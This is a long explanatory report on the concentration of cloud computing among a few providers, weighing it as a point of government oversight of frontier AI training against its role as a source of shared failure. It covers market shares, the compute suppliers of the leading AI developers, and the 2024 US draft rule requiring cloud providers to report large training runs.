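# Cloud concentration: a point of oversight for frontier AI and a source of shared failure

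## Cloud computing and the two claims about concentration

Cloud computing is the renting of computing power, storage and software over a network. The cloud provider runs the machines in large data centres, and its customers pay for what they use. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, written by Mell and Grance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the standard definition. It describes a shared pool of resources that a customer can take up and give back "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". Data centres are expensive to build, but the cost per machine falls as they grow, so a few very large providers, called hyperscalers, have most of the business. The main ones are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers include banks, government departments and companies that build artificial intelligence.

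The small number of cloud providers is the basis for two claims, one about a benefit of concentration and the other about a risk. The oversight claim is that a government that wants to know who is training a powerful AI model, or to stop them, has only a handful of companies to ask. The shared-failure claim is that one fault, attack or bad decision can disable many services at once because they depend on the same few providers. Both claims can be true, but they rest on different facts about how the cloud works, and market-share figures are not enough to settle either.

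### What a customer rents

Cloud providers sell services at several layers. The lowest is infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents machines and installs everything on them. These are sometimes whole physical computers ("bare metal") but more often virtual machines, which are parts of a computer that software keeps separate from one another. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and tools such as databases, and the customer brings a program and data. With software as a service, the provider supplies a finished product, such as email that opens in a browser.

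The layer determines who has to prepare for a breakdown. Customers who rent virtual machines must spread them over several locations and arrange for replacements themselves, according to AWS's customer documentation. For managed storage and databases, Amazon runs everything underneath, and the customer sees only an address to which programs send requests. This saves the customer work but leaves them knowing less about the underlying systems. Different companies can also run different layers, so a firm that buys payroll software may depend on a cloud provider with which it has no contract.

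Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each covering one area, and divide each region into availability zones built to fail separately. AWS has 39 regions and 123 zones, according to TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones*. AWS's white paper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (2022) describes the design. Each region has at least three zones, up to about 100 kilometres apart, with their own power, cooling and network links. A flood or a broken substation should therefore take out only one zone, while data can still pass between zones within milliseconds. Engineers also stagger software updates so that a bad one does not reach every zone in a region at once. Regions are further apart than zones and more isolated from each other. Amazon once considered joining them into a single global network but dropped the idea because errors could have spread between regions, according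 to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

Distance between sites protects against fires and floods, but does less against faults in the software that runs all of them. The main division in that software is between the control plane and the data plane. The control plane starts, configures and routes the provider's services. To launch one virtual machine, it must find a computer with room, attach a network connection and a disk, and issue credentials. The data plane does the everyday work, such as running the machine once it exists or fetching a file. Control planes have more components and fail more often, so AWS builds its data planes to keep working in their last known state when the control plane is down.

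Customers can do the same if they pay for spare machines. Suppose a service needs six machines and runs in three zones. With three machines in each zone, it can lose a zone and keep running normally. With only two in each, it would have to request replacements through the control plane during the outage. The safer arrangement uses nine machines instead of six, or 50% more.

A few AWS services are exceptions to the regional pattern. The system that manages customers' permissions and the one that manages internet addresses both run worldwide, but each has its control plane in a single region, us-east-1 in Northern Virginia. Creating a new load balancer (which spreads incoming traffic over several machines) or certain kinds of database in almost any region requires creating an address record, and that request goes through Virginia. A fault there could therefore block the recovery plan of a company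 that runs entirely in Frankfurt. AWS publishes a list of these dependencies and advises customers to keep them out of their recovery plans.

### Who holds the market

Market shares usually come from Synergy Research Group, which estimates them from providers' revenues. Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), dated July 30, put Amazon at 28% of worldwide enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 15%. In the trade press, Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reported Synergy's third-quarter figures in early November. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the figures for a year earlier.

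| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| The three together | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Worldwide quarterly spending | $107 billion | $143 billion | $168 billion |

Synergy counts infrastructure services, platform services and hosted private cloud, meaning machines that a provider reserves for one customer. In public cloud alone, the three held 67% in the second quarter. Other researchers define the market differently, so shares from different firms are not directly comparable. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025*, for instance, lists bare metal and container services among its categories and does not mention hosted private cloud.

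The combined share of the three rose slowly from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, and has since fallen back. Newer sellers of computing for AI account for part of the change. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave have 2% each. All these figures measure money, so they leave out the computing that a company does for itself in its own data centres, and they do not show who owns enough AI chips for the largest jobs.

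### Few places to watch

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for oversight. It compares cloud providers to banks, which anti-money-laundering law requires to establish who their customers are, keep records and block suspect payments, because money passes through them. Cloud providers are in a similar position with advanced AI, because a large training run (the computation that produces a model) takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips close together, and many developers rent them. One provider usually serves several AI firms, and there are far fewer providers able to supply computing on that scale than there are banks. An authority can also narrow down which customers to oversee largely by the size of their orders, ignoring everyone below a threshold of compute (computing power, counted in operations or chip-hours).

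Under the proposal, providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and in some cases cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Providers already have much of this information because they need it for billing, including which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much internet traffic went in and out. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains how such data can distinguish training from ordinary use, because a cluster that answers users' questions has constant internet traffic, while a cluster that is training a model mostly reads data stored nearby.

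A provider cannot use this method to learn what the model is for. Heim and colleagues accept that checking the type of training data, or whether a customer ran a particular safety test, would at present require direct access to the customer's code and data. So a provider could report that a customer ran a very large job in March, but could say little about whether the result was dangerous.

Companies that train models in their own data centres pose a harder problem. The proposal covers them, so that no company can avoid oversight by calling its work internal. But unlike a bank, which reports on somebody else, these companies would report on their own research departments, which is the kind of self-reporting the scheme was meant to improve on. Developers might also disguise their workloads or move to countries with laxer rules, so Heim, Anderljung and Belfield want many governments to adopt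 the scheme together. Some risky models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and his co-authors also warn that central control of compute invites abuse by officials and companies, and that some things "are better ungoverned".

### Shared causes of failure

Concern about shared failure developed slowly, mainly among financial regulators. In *Third-party dependencies in cloud services* (2019), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, saw no immediate danger to financial stability but noted the potential concentration of providers. By 2023 the concern had spread beyond finance. *Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that critical infrastructure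 increasingly depended on cloud computing and that risk management policy had to adapt.

Cloud concentration matters to insurers because insurance works only if most customers do not claim at the same time. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) models two regimes. In the standard regime, interruptions strike policyholders separately, and premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. In the stressed regime, a provider fails and every policyholder who uses it suffers a loss in proportion to how much of its business runs there. Losses continue after the provider recovers, because customers must still restore data and restart programs. The same failure can also destroy back-ups. When a data centre of the French provider OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost back-ups stored in the same building.

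Attackers add to the risk of shared failure because they choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a set of firms whose AI agents all depend on one supplier. In the model, the supplier becomes a more valuable target as more firms depend on it, and past some threshold a rational attacker concentrates on it. The model's numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning gives reason to doubt that a provider's accident record is a full guide to its risk.

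Customers would not necessarily be safer with their own machines. Hyperscalers spend heavily on security and spare capacity, and many customers would have more outages without them. But a sector that builds on the same few suppliers acquires a dependency that individual firms "cannot see from their own vantage point" (*The AI Resilience Gap*, 2026).

The two claims support different kinds of supervision. Oversight through the cloud uses the provider to observe or restrain its customers. Its main tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires the provider to establish who a customer is and who controls it. Oversight of the cloud supervises the provider itself, chiefly to keep its services running. It often begins with designation, in which an authority formally names a provider as critical. A provider could be excellent at reporting on its customers and still have frequent outages.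 The two aims can also conflict, because customers are easier to watch when there are few providers, while resilience may require more of them. Cutting off a customer also causes an outage for that customer's own users.

### Concentration and correlation

Market concentration describes who gets the revenue, while correlation describes whether failures happen together. Correlation can be low in a concentrated market or high in a fragmented one. Two AWS customers may share little beyond the permissions system if one runs plain virtual machines in Ireland and the other uses a managed database in Oregon. Two firms with rival cloud providers may both rely on a software supplier that runs on only one of those providers. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of a defective batch of hard drives, which can fail across several availability zones at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*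 (2026), on insuring AI agents, classes dependence on the three hyperscalers as a single point of failure and reserves "correlation" for separate deployments that suffer from one outside trigger, such as a change in legal doctrine. Here, a correlated failure means any failure of several services at the same time from a shared cause.

A calculation shows how much the shared cause matters. Suppose two services are each down 0.1% of the time, or 8.76 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year.

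Now suppose that half of each service's downtime comes from a provider they share. Whenever the provider fails, both services fail. That happens 0.05% of the time, or about 4.4 hours a year, which is about 500 times the previous joint downtime. Yet each service is still down for 8.76 hours a year, so neither company could find the difference in its own records. The total time with at least one service down falls from about 17.5 hours a year to 13.1.

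The contrast grows with the reliability and number of services. The multiple is roughly the fraction of downtime that is shared divided by the fraction of time each service is down, so it would be 5,000 for services that are down only 0.01% of the time. Three independent services that are each down 0.1% of the time would be down together for about 0.03 seconds a year, while three that share the provider would still be down together for 4.4 hours.

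Whether it matters that services fail at the same time depends on what they do. Two online shops that go down on the same afternoon lose about as much as they would on different afternoons. Simultaneous failure matters more for two banks that must settle payments with each other, or for a hospital system and its fallback.

In *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, written for the EU's securities regulator, Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) modelled shared failure among 20 clearing members, the firms that deal directly with a clearing house. They defined a systemic event as the same three members being out together for at least two hours. On their figures, a firm with its own systems has a 0.18% chance of a new outage in any hour and a 78% chance per hour of fixing one. In the cloud, outages are rarer (0.056%) but slower to fix (24%). Those rates imply nearly the same average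 downtime in both settings, about 0.23%, but the systemic event was around a thousand times more likely in the cloud.

The multiple is too high to take literally. The model assumes that firms outside the cloud fail independently, which Asensio and colleagues concede exaggerates the contrast, and the data came from clearing houses' disclosures and one provider's record of its outages. The findings on remedies are more useful. When outages cause harm only after eight hours, doubling the speed of repair reduced risk more than halving the number of incidents. Giving each firm a back-up with a second provider reduced the risk to about what it would be without the cloud, as long as the two providers do not tend to fail together. A firm might still not buy a back-up, since it pays the whole cost and much of the benefit goes to others, and Asensio and colleagues concluded that regulators may have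 to require it.

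## Who supplies the computing power of the leading AI developers

Revenue shares in the cloud market don't show who owns the chips that train AI models or who uses them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, estimates ownership and use separately. To compare different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number for the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. A million seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

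Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates include computing power used for research, training and running finished models for users. The main suppliers in the last column come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range | Whose machines, mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
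| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their computing power, used 2.9 million of that, or 48%. So about half of the leading developers' compute ran on the machines of an outside provider, which could keep records of it. For the other half, oversight through the cloud would mostly mean a company reporting on itself. The 48% is only a rough guide, because the ranges are wide and the developers have signed many contracts since.

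### Renting from an outside company

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over several years: about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years. The company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put its total commitments at $750 billion in September.

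Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, has been an investor in the company since 2019. Oracle and CoreWeave are closer to independent providers. Oracle, long known for databases, increased its capital spending from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Oracle's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales to data centres at 7% to 8%. CoreWeave is the best known of the specialised AI clouds, or "neoclouds", whose main business is renting out AI chips.

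An independent provider is the simplest case for oversight because it has the billing records and owns no shares in the customer that it would want to protect. Oversight is harder when providers subcontract. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some AI computing from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. The neocloud may then not know who is using the machines it runs, and Microsoft, which knows the customer, does not operate the building. A reporting rule would have to specify which company files the report.

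A provider can also depend on a customer's money even if the customer doesn't own it. The analyst Patience noted in November that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, which means that lenders consider it a risky borrower. A provider in that position would have trouble cutting off a large customer, even if the rules required it.

### Renting from an investor

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its suppliers to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the following weeks. The company owns little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4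 Billion* (2026). All its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totaled $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The table below lists Anthropic's larger cloud contracts. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), those for SpaceX from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and those for the two neoclouds from Patience.

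| Supplier | Commitment | Relation to Anthropic | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Investor and competitor | Serious breach by Google that it fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Investor and competitor | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor and competitor | The same for Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |
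| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Competitor | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Specialised cloud | Depends on financing not yet found |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Specialised cloud | Anthropic may terminate, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines, under contracts that run to 2033 or 2036. The SpaceX figure, by contrast, is a ceiling. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month. But the contracts allow SpaceX, a competitor that supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute, to give notice of termination on one agreement in January 2027 and on the other in March. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that Anthropic could lose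 the first block of machines by early April and the second by the end of May, before the capacity meant to replace them arrives.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. Zinner describes the terms for Google and Amazon. Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of the same shares under an agreement signed in April, and will provide up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own limit. All three companies also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or for their products.

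A cloud provider that has invested in an AI developer has the same technical view of a training run on its machines as an independent provider, but it sees only part of the work of a developer that uses several providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has written software that distributes its work over four families of chips at several providers. This would hardly hide a single very large run, because its chips must be close together. But no one provider could work out Anthropic's total compute or tell whether a job continues one that began elsewhere. An authority that wanted the total would need reports from all the providers in a common format.

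A new programme called Anthropic Direct may reduce what cloud providers can observe. Outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for its own use. Anthropic expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, and wants the programme to make up a growing share of its compute. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and finances part of the rent. A partner that manages a data centre would know how much electricity it draws, but would not need the job-by-job billing records on which the oversight proposals rely.

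### Owning the machines

Google had computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its TPUs provided almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used perhaps a third of the total. The rest served Google's other products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can count the chips it delivers but cannot see how Google uses them, so only Google is in a position to report when DeepMind trains a model on Google's machines.

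Meta, the owner of Facebook, is in a similar position but had no cloud business as of early 2026. It uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. It also rents some capacity from Google and CoreWeave, which could observe the runs Meta placed with them. However, Meta could use its own machines for any run it preferred not to disclose.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was the only large company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute, until SpaceX bought it. Outside investors own part of some of its data centres. SpaceX has since become a supplier as well, and rents machines to both Anthropic and Google. Its prospectus recorded one agreement with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters, as Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those suppliers'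 accounts only as part of a bigger total. So even a careful reader of company filings often cannot tell how much one developer rents from one provider.

In China, Alibaba, like Google, is both an AI developer and a major cloud provider. It develops the Qwen models. No public estimate of its AI compute is comparable with the figures above, because Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together. American or European authorities could not expect Alibaba to report to them on what it trains in its own data centres in China. They could ask a cloud provider about Alibaba's training only if Alibaba rented machines from a company under their jurisdiction.

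### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by working out how many Nvidia and other vendors have sold, mostly from the vendors' revenue, and then assigning them to buyers. Nvidia does not publish a breakdown by company, but it discloses the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI divides that share among them using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025, it estimated that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta about 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each. Because all these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs its model many times with different plausible values and reports the median.

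Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the biggest American owners. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

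The figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which one estimate put at more than 100,000 in 2024. Epoch AI considers smuggling significant but far short of the millions of chips China would need to catch up. Epoch AI also cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's compute, which it lists as "other". The figures rate chips by their theoretical top speed, which may not reflect how they compare in real work. The data end in 2025, before most of Anthropic's new contracts took effect.

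Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million, and the five developers used less than a third of them. The companies that own AI compute use much of it to run recommendation systems, search features and the work of ordinary cloud customers. A provider required to report large AI jobs would have to find them among much other work on the same kinds of chips.

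Epoch AI classifies chips by their owner's home country, which may not be where the chips are located. Location matters because a government can enforce its rules most easily on machines in its own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins were the first to map where public cloud chips are located. In October 2023, they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American and three Chinese providers and recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each region. They also interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud providers.

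Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 public cloud regions in 39 countries, which left most countries with none. Of these regions, 101 in 30 countries offered AI chips. China had 27, the United States 22 and all other countries together 52. The United States had eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the newest chip, and the Netherlands had the other. Most Chinese regions had the V100, a chip from 2017. The researchers call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South".

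The census could not show how many chips each region had, because providers treat that number as highly confidential and none of the experts would or could disclose it. The census also left out Google's TPUs and all private data centres, including Meta's. It is now three years old, in a market where OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. The pattern it found is still useful for judging oversight. In 2023, a government outside the United States that wanted to impose conditions on the largest training runs had few suitable machines in its territory.

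### More suppliers, with ownership still concentrated

The number of companies selling AI compute has grown. Early in 2026 Anthropic's main suppliers were Amazon and Google, and by November it had large contracts with at least four others. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* that one of them, the London company Nscale, will provide the machines at a campus in West Virginia. Nvidia's sales fit this trend. Its five largest customers still bought slightly over half of its data-centre products in the quarter to January 2026, but sales to everyone else grew faster.

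But most of the money still goes to a few suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in Anthropic's original filing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX accounted for $389.9 billion (82%) of this, if the SpaceX agreements run to full term.

The smaller suppliers are also the least certain to deliver. Both neocloud contracts in the table above were in doubt by the time Anthropic's shares began trading. Nvidia, which has helped neoclouds grow, said that month that its support would be "disciplined and selective", according to Patience. Across all its suppliers, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depended on somebody else's financing, buildings or approvals or could be terminated.

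SpaceX is the clearest case of a real addition to the pool of suppliers, because it owns large data centres that already work. The neoclouds may last, or they may fail when credit becomes scarce, in which case their customers would probably return to the hyperscalers. For now, an authority could still reach most of the compute that the leading developers rent by dealing with only about ten companies. This concentration helps oversight, but it also means that spreading work over more suppliers gives only limited protection against shared failure, since the main alternatives to one hyperscaler are the other two.

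### Watching a customer that one partly owns

A cloud provider can have a large financial interest in its customer, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, based on a February 2026 valuation that Anthropic's later share price far exceeded. That is nearly seven years of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average about $11 billion a year. If Amazon reported a breach of the rules and an authority stopped a training run, Amazon could lose much more on its stake in Anthropic than on its cloud sales.

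Competition gives providers a different motive. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, and might "gain insight" into its business that would help them compete. That information includes how much compute Anthropic needs, which is close to what providers would record under the oversight proposals. A developer has good commercial reasons to reveal as little of this as possible to a rival. A provider that is both a shareholder and a rival has one reason to be lenient and another to be intrusive, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

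Amazon and Google cannot use their shares to direct what Anthropic trains. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, its founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. This addresses only part of the concern about oversight, which is mainly about the providers' own conduct. When the share price falls, the providers lose as much on non-voting shares as they would on voting ones.

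Heim and colleagues support their proposal by comparing cloud providers with banks, and that comparison offers a better answer. A bank profits from the customers it reports on and may have lent them large sums, but it still reports them because the law sets out what it must report and penalises it for staying silent. A similar rule for cloud providers, tied to a compute threshold, would leave them little discretion. An outside auditor could check the reports against the bills. The provider could also send the figures straight to the authority and keep them from its own AI staff, which would address the competitive problem.

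These safeguards would work best for simple quantities such as chip-hours. They would help less where the provider has to use judgement, for example in deciding whether to believe a customer's explanation for an unusual job. They would not cover Google's training runs on its own machines, for which an authority would need access to the records, either directly or through an auditor.

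## The US plan to have cloud providers report large AI training runs, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the US government worked on a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a very large AI model. The Commerce Department published a full draft in January 2024 but had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The draft never took effect, but it is detailed enough to show what oversight through the cloud would require and where it would fall short.

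### Customer checks borrowed from banking

The plan began with a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no duty to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed giving providers a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best existing models. It advised against banning Chinese customers outright, arguing that a provider can limit or end access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

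Under their scheme, a provider would count the chip-hours each customer used and convert them into arithmetic operations. It would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. For the check, the customer would supply proof of incorporation, a list of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and a general description of what the compute was for. The provider would tell the government about any customer that matched an official high-risk profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list or the source of its money was unclear.

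Egan and Heim expected this to affect very few customers, since most use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. Providers would also know about large customers well in advance, because anyone who wants thousands of chips in one connected cluster usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

Egan and Heim concluded from the history of bank regulation that a cloud reporting scheme would need substantial penalties from the start. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Some split large transactions into smaller ones to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim also concluded that developers might try to split up training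 runs in the same way.

### Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. It required three groups to report to the government. Developers had to report on their largest models, including how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the models did in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Cloud providers had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

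The legal basis for the reports from developers and cluster owners was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. For the reports from cloud providers, it was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president control dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order could therefore make American developers report on themselves, but it could make cloud providers report only on foreign customers. The five leading developers whose compute Epoch AI estimated all belong to American companies, so a cloud provider would not ordinarily have had to report on any of them.

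The Commerce Department drafted a separate rule for developers and cluster owners in September 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second over links of 300 gigabits per second or faster. Companies would have had to report their plans for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. The draft would have covered fewer clusters than the order, which had set the link speed at 100 gigabits per second.

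### The draft rule for cloud providers

The rule for cloud providers, published on January 29, 2024, combined training reports, which came from Biden's order, with identity checks, which went back to Executive Order 13984. Trump signed that order on January 19, 2021, at the end of his first term, to counter foreign hackers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), hackers could rent an American server, use it in an attack and quickly move to another, often through foreign resellers who kept no record of their names.

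The identity checks would have required each provider to have a written programme for telling foreign customers from American ones. The provider would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and every foreign beneficial owner, defined as a person who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The minimum information was a name, an address, a means of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. The department left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check. The duty would have applied to accounts of any size, from free trials to giant clusters, and to services such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers.

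The training reports were much narrower. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. A provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The duty applied once the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction. That term included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape by deliberately avoiding the facts. It then had 15 days to file a report with:

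- the customer's identity, owners, payment details and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and end dates;
- the main type of AI chip;
- the measures protecting the model weights, and any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

Because the duty covered transactions that could lead to training, the department would often have received the report before the run began.

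Under the draft, if an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in somebody else's building, the company, not the building's owner, files the report. If an American provider invests in a foreign AI developer partly by giving it cloud credits, the investment is also reportable once the provider has reason to believe that the developer will spend the credits on a large training run.

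The draft did not specify how large a model had to be for its training to be reported. It left that to later notices, which the department could update as the technology changed, and mentioned a compute threshold as one possible test. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as American providers, which left a possible way around the rule. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

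### The repeal and what followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. This removed the instructions to collect training reports from cloud providers and to make foreign resellers check their customers. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so the Commerce Department could still have completed the rules for ordinary identity checks. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the whole rule as a proposal. There is no sign since then of a final version, or of any other federal rule that makes cloud providers report training runs.

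The closest thing to a replacement came from export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI chip exports that included a new "red flag", a warning sign that companies should investigate before proceeding with a deal. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it concerned US cloud providers that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. A rule about foreign customers could easily miss this case, because a subsidiary incorporated in the United States is legally American. But a red flag does not give the government a regular record of who is training what.

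The Trump administration then set out to replace that framework too. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld described the withdrawal as the latest retreat in that effort in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). By then, policy was again focused on who may have the chips, and bills in Congress in 2026 extended that question to chips rented remotely.

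### Four roles for a provider

The draft rule used only part of what a cloud provider could do for a regulator. In 2024, while the rule was still under discussion, Heim and colleagues treated it as the start of a larger scheme in which providers would handle security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. These roles need different data and legal powers, and most of those powers did not exist even before the repeal.

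As a **securer**, the provider protects models, training data and other secrets from theft. It already does much of this with guards, firewalls, software updates and barriers between customers' machines, and it does not need to know what the customer is training. Heim and colleagues judge these defences good enough against opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes care, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. In 2024 the leading AI companies had made only voluntary promises about stronger protection. The law could set a security standard, as it already does for data centres that hold medical or military data, and make meeting it a condition of a provider's licence.

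As a record keeper, the provider logs who used which machines and for how long. Officials could use totals to follow trends in AI development, and individual records to trace a model's developer after an accident or a crime. The provider might report very large runs automatically and release other records only under a warrant or similar demand. IEEPA gave the government a basis for requiring such records on foreign customers, but Congress would probably have to pass a new law to cover American customers.

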